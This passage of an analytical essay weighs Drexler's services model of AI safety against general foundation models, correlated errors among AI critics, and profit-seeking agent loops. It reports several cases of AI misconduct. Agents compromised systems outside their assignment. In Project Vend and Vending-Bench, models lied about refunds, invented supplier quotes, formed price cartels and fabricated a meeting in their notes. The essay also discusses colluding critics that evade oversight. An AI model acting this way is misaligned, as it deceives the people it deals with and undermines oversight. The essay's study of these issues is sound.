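OpenAI did something a little like this after the incident, when it built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems outside its assignment during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI reports that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. It also says that its existing system for monitoring models' reasoning, which it hadn't applied to these runs, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These are the company's own results, and it describes some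 of them as preliminary. They suggest that ordinary product safeguards have a large effect even on agents with impossible tasks, which supports Drexler's view. But a hundredfold reduction applied to 700 attackers would leave about seven, and in July a single agent's discovery brought in hundreds of others within hours.

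## Whether one general model can still provide separate services

Drexler expected that people could manage advanced AI partly because its goals would be bounded, and partly because developers would build it as many specialized systems that people could inspect, test and replace one at a time. Developers now often use one general model for translation, programming, planning and much else. Each request can still be a bounded task, but some of the safety benefits of separate systems may disappear.

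### The expectation of specialized parts

Drexler expected broad ability to come from joining narrower systems together. In one of his examples, a self-driving car that can hold a conversation has separate components for vision, planning, recognizing speech and interpreting what the words mean. He thought that starting from an imagined all-purpose system causes confusion because it makes the problem seem to be how to divide that system, whereas engineers start with parts and combine them.

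He found it "implausible" that training a single system with deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, would be the best way to develop both witty conversation and skilful driving. The two tasks need different inputs and outputs, and it was unclear what scoring would train a system well in both. At the time, researchers had difficulty transferring what a system learned in one game even to similar games.

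Drexler also compared AI systems with human organizations. A chemist and a financial manager can train separately because neither needs most of what the other knows, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit. A single opaque system that did both jobs would still need some division of labour, but the division would be hidden inside the system. When the components are separate, engineers can identify what each one does and test it thoroughly on its own.

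Drexler's services model doesn't strictly require each service to be narrow. He pictures the range of possible tasks as a space that services cover like tiles, with more general services as larger tiles. Many small tiles or a few large ones could cover the same space.

### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, the best-known kind, learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task, or describe the task in a prompt, the text the model receives as input. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report.

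Language models are strong evidence against Drexler's general expectation that broad ability would come from combining specialized systems, because what they learn for one task helps with many others. They bear less directly on his remark about conversation and driving, which concerned reinforcement learning, because they acquire most of their breadth by predicting text.

A 2023 forum post explained the economics with invented prices. In its example, automating any one task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The two methods cost the same for one task, but for 100 tasks, separate systems cost $100 trillion and the general model costs less than $1.1 trillion.

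On these assumptions, automation would spread quickly once somebody had paid for the general model, instead of moving gradually from cheap tasks to expensive ones. Only a few companies could afford to train such a model, so most AI systems would be built from a handful of base models, and a fault in one of them could affect services throughout the economy. According to the post, this concentration might also make AI development easier to control.

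The author still agreed with much of Drexler's model, and expected some specialization to return because large models are expensive to run. Suppose a company spends $1 million to fine-tune and shrink a general model for translation, and saves one cent on each request. The company recovers the cost after 100 million requests, which a popular translation service could reach quickly. An AI system that did the work of a chief executive would handle far fewer requests and need much broader knowledge, so the savings might never cover the cost of shrinking it.

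In his own reassessment that year, Drexler accepted that language models had weakened his case that a unified system would be more complicated to build than a set of services. But he argued that general ability makes specialization easier, and that developers still specialize general models through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts, which makes the models cheaper and more reliable.

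Some recent evidence indicates that specialized systems can compete on quality. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, simulated twelve workers who each chose jobs according to one of ten hidden rules, and asked AI systems to identify the rules after watching one round. Classifiers trained only for this task were right 42 to 53 per cent of the time. Two general models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were right 33 and 50 per cent of the time. The comparison is incidental to their experiment and covers one artificial task, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a specialized system can match a recent general model on a narrow task. The general models needed no training for the task, however, which saves a lot of work if the task seldom comes up.

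### Separate roles in an open agency

Even if one model can do every job, developers can still keep the jobs separate. Drexler called his proposal for doing this an "open agency". In it, a person prompts AI models with a goal, which produce a variety of plans. Other models criticize the plans and help people choose among them. Agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while monitors report on the results so that people can revise the plan.

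Drexler thinks a single agent is suitable for driving or playing a board game, where decisions have to be quick. He recommends an open agency for work such as building a factory or developing a drug. A unified agent might not reveal its real plan, but the planners in an open agency have to write their plans down for other systems to use, and people can reject any plan that is poorly explained.

Written plans don't guarantee openness. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, the model's ordinary summary contained hidden information. Still, a written plan gives people something to examine and test.

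Drexler says that his proposal describes roles, and that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of them. An open agency could therefore consist of one model called many times. But he wants the critics and monitors to be diverse and independent, which is hard if they are all copies of the system they are checking.

### Four kinds of unity

Several calls to AI models can form a single system by sharing weights (a network's parameters), memory, goals or control. The examples in the table show that each kind of sharing can occur without the others.

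| Kind of unity | What the calls have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | The same trained network | Two strangers use one chatbot for unrelated questions |
| Shared memory | Records that one call leaves and another reads | Models from rival companies consult the same public database |
| Shared goals | A result that each call tries to bring about beyond its own output | Agents from different developers try to raise the same charity's income, without any contact |
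| Shared control | A person or program that decides when each call runs and what happens to its answer | A hospital sends scans to one company's model and bills to another's |

The classic unified agent has all four. A general model that answers separate requests need only have shared weights, so the fact that a single network now does the work of many services doesn't by itself show that the services have become one agent.

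Suppose an engineer needs a metal bracket for a hot part of an engine. A short program calls the same language model three times. The drafting call receives the specification and returns a design. The reviewing call receives the specification and the design, but not the drafting call's reasoning, and lists any faults. The testing call chooses loads and temperatures, runs them through a stress simulator and reports the results. The engineer reads all three outputs and decides whether to make the bracket.

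The calls use the same model weights, and the engineer's program controls them all. They share no memory except the design file, and each call's task ends when it produces its output. This keeps much of what Drexler wanted from separate services. Between calls, the engineer can read the design or discard it, and can let the tester, but not the drafter, use the simulator.

Using one general model for every role loses other benefits of separate services. A specialized critic of brackets would have little ability outside that task, so it couldn't write a computer virus. A general model may well be able to write one, so the engineer has to rely on its training and the limits on each call to prevent that. Developers also can't retrain the critic without changing the drafter and the tester, unless they make a separate copy of the model for each role.

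The greatest loss may be independent checking. If the model has wrongly learned that a certain alloy stays strong at high temperatures, the drafter may choose that alloy, the critic may approve it, and the tester may see no reason to simulate the bracket at the temperature where it fails. The engineer then has three reassuring reports that all depend on the same mistake.

Sharing more than weights could make this worse. If the critic reads the drafter's reasoning, it may accept the drafter's argument for the alloy. If developers train all three calls together and reward them when a design passes, they reward the critic for being lenient. Farquhar and colleagues observed a similar effect in a model that learned to write easy tests for the programs it would write next.

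### How well copies of a model check each other

Three checkers that each miss 10 per cent of faults will all miss the same fault only once in a thousand cases if their errors are independent. But if they always make the same errors, they will miss one fault in ten, which is no better than a single checker.

Beaumaster and Schrater measured this kind of overlap using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players depend on each other's hints. They gave each simulated player one of two secret conventions for hints, then asked copies of a language model to identify each player's convention from the opening rounds of 250 games. When there was evidence about a player, Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong about 11 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, three copies would all have misread the same player in about 0.15 per cent of cases, but they did so in 9 per cent.

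We can express the overlap as the number of independent observers who would all fail equally often:

n = ln(P) / ln(p)

Here p is the chance that one copy is wrong and P is the chance that all three are. For Opus 5.5, n is about 1.11, so the second and third copies added very little. GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model from OpenAI, was wrong 32 per cent of the time, but three copies of it were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers. Opus 5.5 was still the better choice, because all three of its copies were wrong in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. But three copies of Opus 5.5 were much less reliable than its individual accuracy would suggest.

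Much of the overlap arose because some players were hard for any model to read. The rest was specific to each model and was largest for Opus 5.5. Letting Opus 5.5 reason for much longer used 13 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) but did not make its copies more independent. Using different Claude models helped somewhat. Three of them were all wrong in 7.5 per cent of cases, even though each was less accurate than Opus 5.5.

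Song's (2026) study of reviewing, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, is closer to the engineer's situation. It used 30 pieces of work produced by Claude Opus 4.6, including computer code and tutorials, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. These figures come from the first run, and both kinds of pair generally found fewer errors when Song combined reviews from other runs.

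GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone. Song also found no significant difference between reviews in a fresh session and reviews in the conversation that produced the work. This gives little support to the idea that separate memory is enough to make a copy a good critic, though the two conditions also differed in whether the reviewer saw the original request.

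*Verification Mirage* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested six models on questions about medical images, then had each model judge wrong answers from all six in a fresh context that didn't show which model had written them. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, after adjustment for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were. The engineer in our example could hide the drafter's reasoning from the critic and still get a biased review.

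### Why different models are only a partial remedy

Using another company's model as the critic restores only part of the lost independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A model acting as judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it shared their mistakes.

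Combining many models can be less accurate than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) helps to explain why adding models soon stops helping. It implies that, when we average the answers of N equally accurate models, they are worth

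N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies. At that level, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of them could be worth more than 1.3. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. With a correlation of 0.2, three people would be worth about 2.1.

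Sharing weights makes services less independent, but today's separately trained models are also far from independent, so separate training has less of an advantage than it first appears to. Drexler's specialized services might have been more independent, since developers would have trained them on different material for different purposes, but these studies tested general models, so they don't show whether this is true.

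The engineer would probably gain more from a check that doesn't depend on what a language model has learned. The stress simulator calculates from the laws of physics, so it can expose the weak alloy even if every model has wrongly learned that the alloy is strong, but only if somebody simulates the bracket at the right temperature. That is a good reason for the engineer to choose some of the tests.

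### General ability and shared goals

In the comments on Shah's 2019 summary, one reader suggested that generality and goal-directedness were probably independent. If researchers found one learning algorithm that was best at everything, they could put it into every AI service without making any service more like an agent. Another participant mostly agreed, but predicted that somebody would then build an AGI agent because services would not yet have captured all the economic benefits.

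General ability doesn't create a goal by itself. But a foundation model is one trained network that performs many services, which is different from one algorithm that trains many services. Training may leave an unintended goal in the network's weights, and every call to the network would then carry that goal, even if the calls shared no memory.

Suppose each training run has a 1 per cent chance of producing a harmful goal. The chance that the drafter, critic and tester all have harmful goals is one in a million if they come from separate runs that fail independently, but one in a hundred if they share a model. The chance that at least one has a harmful goal is about 3 per cent with separate runs and 1 per cent with a shared model. Separate models are therefore safer when one sound critic is enough to prevent harm, while a shared model is safer when one bad component is enough to cause it.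 The open agency depends on sound critics, so shared weights are a particular problem for it.

A service built on a general model is also easier to turn into something else than a specialized program that can only translate. Drexler observed in 2023 that a language model can readily play an agent with dangerous ambitions if a prompt leads it to.

In his 2019 report, Drexler argued that developers can readily prevent collusion among highly capable AI systems. Conditions he thinks help include giving the systems different knowledge, abilities and roles, and using critics that compete to find faults and don't remember earlier rounds. Developers can give copies of one model different roles and erase their memories, but the copies start with the same knowledge and abilities. Drexler later suggested using training and prompts to make the copies more diverse. Beaumaster and Schrater tried a simple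 version of this in Hanabi by swapping the labels of the two conventions for half the copies. This removed one shared habit, but the teams still did worse than teams with independent errors would have.

Copies of a model that share an unwanted goal might be able to cooperate without communicating, though they can coordinate much more closely if they communicate, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026. A critic that shared the drafter's goal could deliberately approve a faulty bracket, and its report might look exactly like an honest mistake.

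## How bounded tasks can add up to an open-ended agent

In sections 12.10 and 14.8 of his report, Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, or between agents and non-agents. He asks researchers to work on the risk of an accidental agent by designing systems that stay stable and transparent, and by studying how such an agent would behave. He doesn't describe what connections between services would produce one, but a very simple arrangement is enough. Every service in it can pass the four tests of a bounded task while the arrangement as a whole fails them.

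### A loop of short tasks

Suppose that the owner of a small shop writes one line in a file, "Run this shop at a profit". This is a standing objective, an instruction that stays in force until somebody withdraws it. She then writes a short program that repeats five steps:

1. It reads the objective and a log of earlier results.
2. It sends both to a planning service, which names the one task that would help most next.
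3. It sends that task to a working service, with a budget and a deadline.
4. It adds the result to the log.
5. It goes back to step 1.

If the shop sells drinks in an office building, the log might contain these entries.

| Round | Task that the planning service chose | Result in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare three suppliers' prices for cola | The cheapest charges $0.60 a can |
| 2 | Order 48 cans from that supplier | Cost $28.80, delivery on Thursday |
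| 3 | Set a price | $1.50 a can |
| 40 | Find out why sales have fallen | A café downstairs sells cola for $1.20 |
| 41 | Ask the café's supplier about its terms | The supplier would drop the café in return for an order of 2,000 cans |
| 42 | Find a lender for the larger order | One lender would advance the money |

Each task is short and has a definite result. The service that looks for a lender stops when it finds one, and its success doesn't depend on what later happens to the café. The planning service's task is also bounded, since it names one task and stops. It can plan for profit without having profit as its own goal, just as a lawyer can advise on a client's interests without sharing them. But by round 42 the system as a whole is arranging a loan to cut off a competitor's supplies, and it will then move on to whatever looks profitable next.

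Drexler's argument that long investments waste effort during a short task also doesn't apply to the loop. An agent with a 50-step task would never build the equipment in the earlier example, which took 100 steps, but the planning service can assign the first 50 steps to one worker and the last 50 to another. Neither wastes effort, because building is its whole task. Limiting the length of each task therefore doesn't limit how far ahead the whole system can invest.

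The goal is in the owner's file, so she could replace the planning service with another company's model and the next round would still be directed at profit. Of the kinds of unity described earlier, the calls have shared memory, shared control and a shared goal, whether or not they share weights.

This makes the goal much easier to change than one that training has left in a network. If the owner replaces the line with "Sell the remaining stock, pay the bills and close", the next round will start closing the shop. But by round 42 the log contains traces of other aims, such as winning over the café's supplier, and a planning service that reads them may keep pursuing them after the owner has changed the objective.

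### Removing one part at a time

If the program erases the log after each round, the planning service starts again with only the objective and might compare cola prices for ever. If it can check the shop's bank balance, stock and inbox, however, it can work out much of what has already happened. Without a log, the loop is worse at plans that take several rounds, such as building the equipment, but its objective still has no end. A thermostat similarly keeps no records but can hold a room at the same temperature indefinitely.

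If the program can't restart itself, the objective stays in the file, but nothing happens until a person asks for another round. Each round is then close to an ordinary service for a client. The amount of protection depends on whether the person reads the proposed task first. Reading 500 proposals a day at a minute each takes more than eight hours, so the owner will be tempted to approve tasks unread or automate the approval. The services must also be unable to start the program, since a service that can set a timer could bring back the automatic restarts.

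Removing the program's power to choose tasks has the largest effect. Suppose the owner writes the list herself: count the cans every morning, and if any drink falls below ten cans, reorder it from one named supplier. The program can keep its log and restart itself for years, but it will never approach a lender. The owner could delete the standing objective without changing what the program does. This protection fails if the list includes a task as broad as "do whatever raises sales", because whichever service receives that task then chooses what to do.

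The loop is open-ended because it repeatedly chooses tasks by how well they serve an objective that can't be completed. Its memory helps it choose better tasks, and the automatic restart lets it continue without anyone's consent.

The owner could also keep all three parts and change the objective. She might ask the program to run the shop until 30 June on $500, then hand over the cash and stop. That loop could make thousands of calls over several months, but it would still have an end date. A loop told to increase a bank balance is open-ended even if each round takes a second and somebody unplugs it after a minute. An agent could do more in a longer task, but we have to look at its goal to see whether anything there would make it stop.

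### Ngo's argument

Owners don't have to build such a loop, but commercial pressure might encourage them to. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, makes this case. Ngo, who works on AI safety, was broadly sympathetic to the forecast that AI services would replace people in most jobs that are cognitively difficult well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he argued that even if the first superintelligence were a system of services, it would be much more like an agent with an open-ended goal than Drexler claimed.

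Ngo describes a chief executive who gets strategic advice from one AI system and has another carry it out. Once she can no longer improve on the advice or its execution, the company has no reason to keep her. The separate systems then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an objective such as "maximise shareholder value". This is the shop owner's loop on a larger scale. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

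Ngo also expects developers to train an overseer to coordinate the other services, because combining services to do unfamiliar tasks requires a broad understanding of the world. The overseer would probably need arbitrarily long training episodes, because it would have to carry out complex plans and monitor their progress. If the overseer learned a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal.

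Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer by dividing the overseer into bounded services too. Drexler's report offers a basis for this answer in section 19.6, where he lists tasks such as consulting users, choosing and configuring systems, supplying resources and monitoring quality, and says that each is bounded in scope and duration. Ngo thought they would then disagree about whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one. He doubted it, because many complex tasks don't separate easily. His example was writing his essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how several services would share that work.

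The loop shows that the danger could remain even if Drexler is right in this dispute. Its planning service acts as the overseer and is made up entirely of bounded calls, yet the system still pursues profit without end.

Dividing the overseer does help in another way, depending on how developers train the planning service. If they train it to answer one question at a time, the open-ended goal can remain in the file, where the owner can change it. But training it on the shop's total profit over several years may teach it to value long-term profit itself, and it would then bring that goal to the next round regardless of what the owner had written. This is the main reason Ngo's long episodes are dangerous.

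He also observed that the services model requires each service to perform "a specific known task". If any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, though the brain as a whole is plainly an agent. The shop's log is easier to understand than a brain, since each entry is a plain description of a task. But someone who checked each entry separately might approve them all, because the plan against the café becomes clear only when we read rounds 40 to 42 together.

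### Drexler's two replies

In section 6 of his report, Drexler rejects the common assumption that a system of intelligent agents must behave as one large agent. The assumption draws some of its appeal from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. Drexler points out that these conditions can be very easy to meet. An agent that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it has no other choices to be inconsistent with. He adds that even if every agent in a system has a utility function, the system need not have one.

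A standard example from voting theory shows why. Three services vote on how to improve the shop, and each has different priorities.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cut prices | Advertise | Open longer |
| B | Advertise | Open longer | Cut prices |
| C | Open longer | Cut prices | Advertise |

Two of the three services prefer cutting prices to advertising, two prefer advertising to opening longer, and two prefer opening longer to cutting prices. Although each service's own preferences are consistent, the majority preferences form a cycle. No utility function can represent that cycle, because it would have to give cutting prices a higher value than itself.

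Drexler also notes that AI services can compete for a job or criticize one another's proposals, and that a client can choose which of two rival services to ask. Someone who treats all the services as a single agent assumes that the client has no such choice.

These points refute the claim that any collection of services must become a unified agent. They don't show that the owner's loop avoids becoming one, because its standing objective supplies the single ranking that the three voters lacked. If all three services estimate how much profit each option would bring, the program can rank the options by their average estimates, and that ranking can't be circular. Competition between the services would make the loop better at finding profit. Drexler accepts in section 6.9 that combinations of services could implement complex agents "up to and including" a unitary AGI.

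Drexler's other reply, in section 19.8, concerns tendencies that no planner directs. He calls them tropisms, the biological word for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. An economy full of AI services would tend to advance every aim on Bostrom's list, because software that disrupted its own operation would lose its users, competition would improve technology, and services would gain resources by selling things people want. Drexler thinks calling this a "superintelligent will" would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem, which might be a useful comparison but doesn't make the ecosystem an agent. He also considers it circular to argue that such a system would turn itself into an agent to gain power, since only an agent would do so for that reason.

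This is true of an economy. When a drought in one country raises the price of wheat, farmers elsewhere plant more for their own reasons, and nobody has to compare plans for the world's wheat supply. The shop's loop, however, compares plans in step 2 of every round. If the café's supplier refuses to cooperate, the planning service will look for another way to raise profit because the same objective is still in the file. An economy also has no file in which someone could change its goal.

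So neither reply answers Ngo's example of a company run for shareholder value, though both would apply to a marketplace of many loops with different owners and objectives. Such a marketplace could still be harmful, as human markets can be, but we would look for the cause in how the loops interact rather than in a single goal that they all serve.

### Money as the objective

Drexler's own example of a dangerous system has the same structure as the loop. In section 18.9, he describes a system that maximizes the flow of money into certain accounts and can call on other AI services. It could therefore get its forecasts, news articles and software from services that each do one limited job. In section 14.8, he says it is possible or even likely that people will build agents with open-ended goals, such as "money-maximizers", and that these agents present particularly difficult problems. He adds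 that the availability of the controls he recommends does not by itself prevent accidents or abuse.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, tried something similar on a very small scale. *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model's published instructions were to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They included no closing date, so the objective was open-ended although the first trial was short.

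Claudius could search the web, contact suppliers, change prices and talk to customers. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. These notes served the same purpose as the log in our example, but they could also preserve mistakes. Claudius claimed for a time to be a person in a blue blazer. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that had never happened, and used that meeting to explain the episode to employees.

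The shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into discounts. One persuaded it to stop offering discount codes, but it started again within days. Anthropic suggested that Claudius's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to please.

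Claudius was therefore very different from Drexler's money-maximizer. Drexler's system learns from reward to increase a flow of money, while Claudius was given the aim of profit only in its instructions, which habits from its earlier training often overrode. A standing objective doesn't determine how hard a model will pursue it. Anthropic mentioned that developers might later use reinforcement learning to reward sound business decisions, which would bring an agent like Claudius closer to Drexler's case.

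### An AI manager and its human supervisors

Anthropic's follow-up report from December, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic gave Claudius better tools for tracking stock and customers. It also told Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which was among the most effective changes.

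Anthropic also added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius. It set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or earning $15,000 in a quarter, and one of its messages ended with "Build the empire". Each target was a bounded task with a number and a deadline, but there was no point at which the business would stop having targets.

Giving Claudius an AI manager was a small test of Ngo's prediction that AI would take over from chief executives, and the results were poor. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thought the shop might have started to make money despite the manager. The manager shared many of Claudius's weaknesses, much as copies of a model do when they check each other's work.

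People still controlled important steps. Claudius couldn't make payments, so it had to ask a person before each purchase. When both AI systems were ready to agree a price for onions to be bought months later, an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another time, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that his colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected to the job itself, and the organizers had to take back control. Keeping a goal in the owner's file is safe only if customers can't persuade the system to follow someone else.

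Ngo's argument applies once people no longer improve the results. In 2025, people still improved results at Anthropic's shop, so the company had both a commercial and a safety reason to keep them involved. As models improve, the commercial reason will weaken before the safety reason does.

### The simulated year

Andon Labs had already developed Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine. In the original version, as The Decoder described it, the model started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and took about 2,000 actions over five to ten hours of real time. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average year-end balance over five runs, and the model's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance.

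Vending-Bench lasts a year, much longer than Claudius's first month in Project Vend, but it is bounded in duration because money earned after the last day doesn't count. Project Vend had no such limit. Vending-Bench has hardly any other bounds, since the model can reinvest its earnings and the instructions invite it to use any means. A fixed end can even encourage some misconduct, such as denying refunds, because a shopkeeper who is about to close for good no longer gains from customers returning.

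*Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports an average balance of $8,017.59 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with a previous record of $5,478.16 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach $63,000, about eight times Opus 4.6's balance. Opus 4.6 also behaved worse than its instructions required. It falsely told a customer that it had processed a refund, deceived suppliers about its past purchases, and tried to coordinate prices with competitors.

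In a competitive version of the test, several models run machines at the same location. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on tests of Anthropic's models, quotes instructions given to Claude Mythos Preview that included a threat to shut down agents that earned too little. This made staying in operation part of the assignment. If a model cheats under those instructions, we can't tell whether it would have worked out for itself that survival was useful.

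Models have behaved very differently in this competition. Claude Opus 4.7 invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers and paid none of the refunds customers requested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quoted real prices, refunded everyone and still made more money, though it took part in price cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8 and less price-fixing, but also lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found deception again. Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a competing offer that didn't exist, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In the company's other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

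Claude Opus 5 set a new record in the summer of 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives the model's average final balance as $11,182, and reports that the model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, so its balance isn't directly comparable with earlier results for models that ran alone. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) adds that the three models exchanged emails under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed.

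The cartels weaken one of Drexler's safeguards. He expected competition between services to protect their clients, and argued that fixed functions can't collude because they can't negotiate. These agents could negotiate, and they did, even though each was trying to increase its own balance. But their agreements were fragile, as he would have predicted.

These results come from a simulation, so no customer lost money, and a model may have treated it as a game. The misconduct also doesn't depend on an open-ended goal, since it occurred during a year with a fixed end. As in the Hugging Face attack, the agents had a score to improve and few limits on how to do it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which draws on a much wider range of tests, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". That is compatible with Andon Labs' findings, because earlier Claude models had already invented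 quotes and coordinated prices.

The results bear on Ngo's argument about competitive pressure. Given the same kind of instruction, some models dealt honestly with suppliers and others committed fraud, so an owner can make a profit-seeking loop safer by choosing a more honest planning service. Competition would push owners towards dishonest services if fraud always paid. GPT-5.5's victory over Opus 4.7 shows that it doesn't always pay, but an owner who looked only at the final balances in the latest competition would have chosen Opus 5.

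## What the claim of little value beyond services asserts

A shop owner has a reason to run a profit-seeking loop only if it gives her something that ordinary services can't. Drexler thinks unified agents would offer their owners very little beyond what services provide. He words this claim differently in different parts of his report. Some versions are almost impossible to dispute, while others depend on costs that nobody had measured in 2019.

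### Three wordings

Drexler titles section 12 "AGI agents offer no compelling value". In his overview, he writes that AGI agents would offer "no unique and substantial value in providing general AI services". In section 14.3, he describes a future in which they have "relatively low marginal instrumental value".

| Wording | What Drexler denies | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| No compelling value | That anyone has a strong practical reason to build an AGI agent | That an AGI agent would be useful |
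| No unique and substantial value | That an AGI agent would do much that nothing else could do | A large benefit that services could also supply, or a small one that they couldn't |
| Relatively low marginal instrumental value | That adding an AGI agent to existing services would help much | A large benefit to people who lack those services, or who want an AGI agent for its own sake |

The marginal value of something is how much it adds to what people already have. A second bridge beside a good one has low marginal value, though a town without a bridge would pay a lot for one. The claim in section 14.3 therefore depends on which services exist when somebody considers building the agent.

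Drexler goes further in his abstract, writing that strongly self-modifying agents "lose their instrumental value". At the end of his overview, he says only that such agents become "optional, rather than overwhelmingly valuable". The milder wordings fit his arguments better, because he compares AGI agents with an alternative and doesn't try to show that they would be useless.

### The steps of the argument

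Sections 12 and 13 contain most of Drexler's case, which we can set out in five steps:

1. People value AI systems for the services they deliver.
2. Development services can produce any new service that people need.
3. People can therefore get whatever an AGI agent would do for them without building one.
4. An AGI agent is harder to build than a set of services, and more dangerous.
5. Nothing that the agent adds is worth the extra difficulty and risk.

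Step 1 is plausible for Drexler's examples, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, since the customer wants the journey, the design or the proof. Step 2 relies on his argument that AI will automate AI research. For step 4, he argues that an AGI agent would need the same abilities as a full set of services, and that developers would also have to fit them into one autonomous system. He conceded in 2023 that language models had weakened this point about complexity.

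The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 5. Someone who can get a result without an AGI agent may still have to pay more for it or wait longer. Drexler counts the "time, cost, and human effort" of acquiring a service as part of its practical value, so his argument also needs the premise that services would be roughly as quick, cheap and easy to direct as the agent. Most of the serious objections are to this premise.

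Step 5 also depends on who bears the risk. Suppose an agent would add $10 million to a company's profits but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $50 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $50 million, so society would be better off without the agent. But if the company could pay only $1 billion before going bankrupt, its expected loss would be $1 million, and it would expect to gain $9 million from building the agent. Drexler could be right that the agent isn't worth its risk, and the company could still have a good financial reason to build it.

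### Four readings

The claim of little value could mean any of four things, and different evidence would count against each.

| Reading | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive services include, by definition, everything useful that an agent could do | No observation could, though an argument might show that such a collection of services is impossible or incoherent |
| Once comprehensive services exist, a unified agent adds little | People who have those services get important results from a unified agent that they couldn't get by ordering services |
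| While services are still developing, they do as well as a unified agent at equal cost | Unified agents repeatedly do better for the same money, time and human effort, even after we subtract the damage they cause |
| Few people will build unified agents | Many developers build them and put them to use |

Drexler supports reading the claim as true by definition in section 13.3, where he says that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. He thinks anyone who expects an AGI agent to provide services beyond CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as unworkable or incoherent. He adds in section 13.5 that general, artificially intelligent agents "are surely useful" but also fall within comprehensive services.

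This makes the claim hard to refute but uninformative. If a company hired a unified agent and tripled its profits, the extra profit would count as the value of a service. Drexler even includes building unaligned AGI agents among the services that CAIS could provide. The definition does help rebut the assumption that services must be narrow or awkward to combine, because a comprehensive collection would include a service that coordinates the others and presents them to the client as a single service. But it doesn't help a client decide whether to prefer an agent with an open-ended goal.

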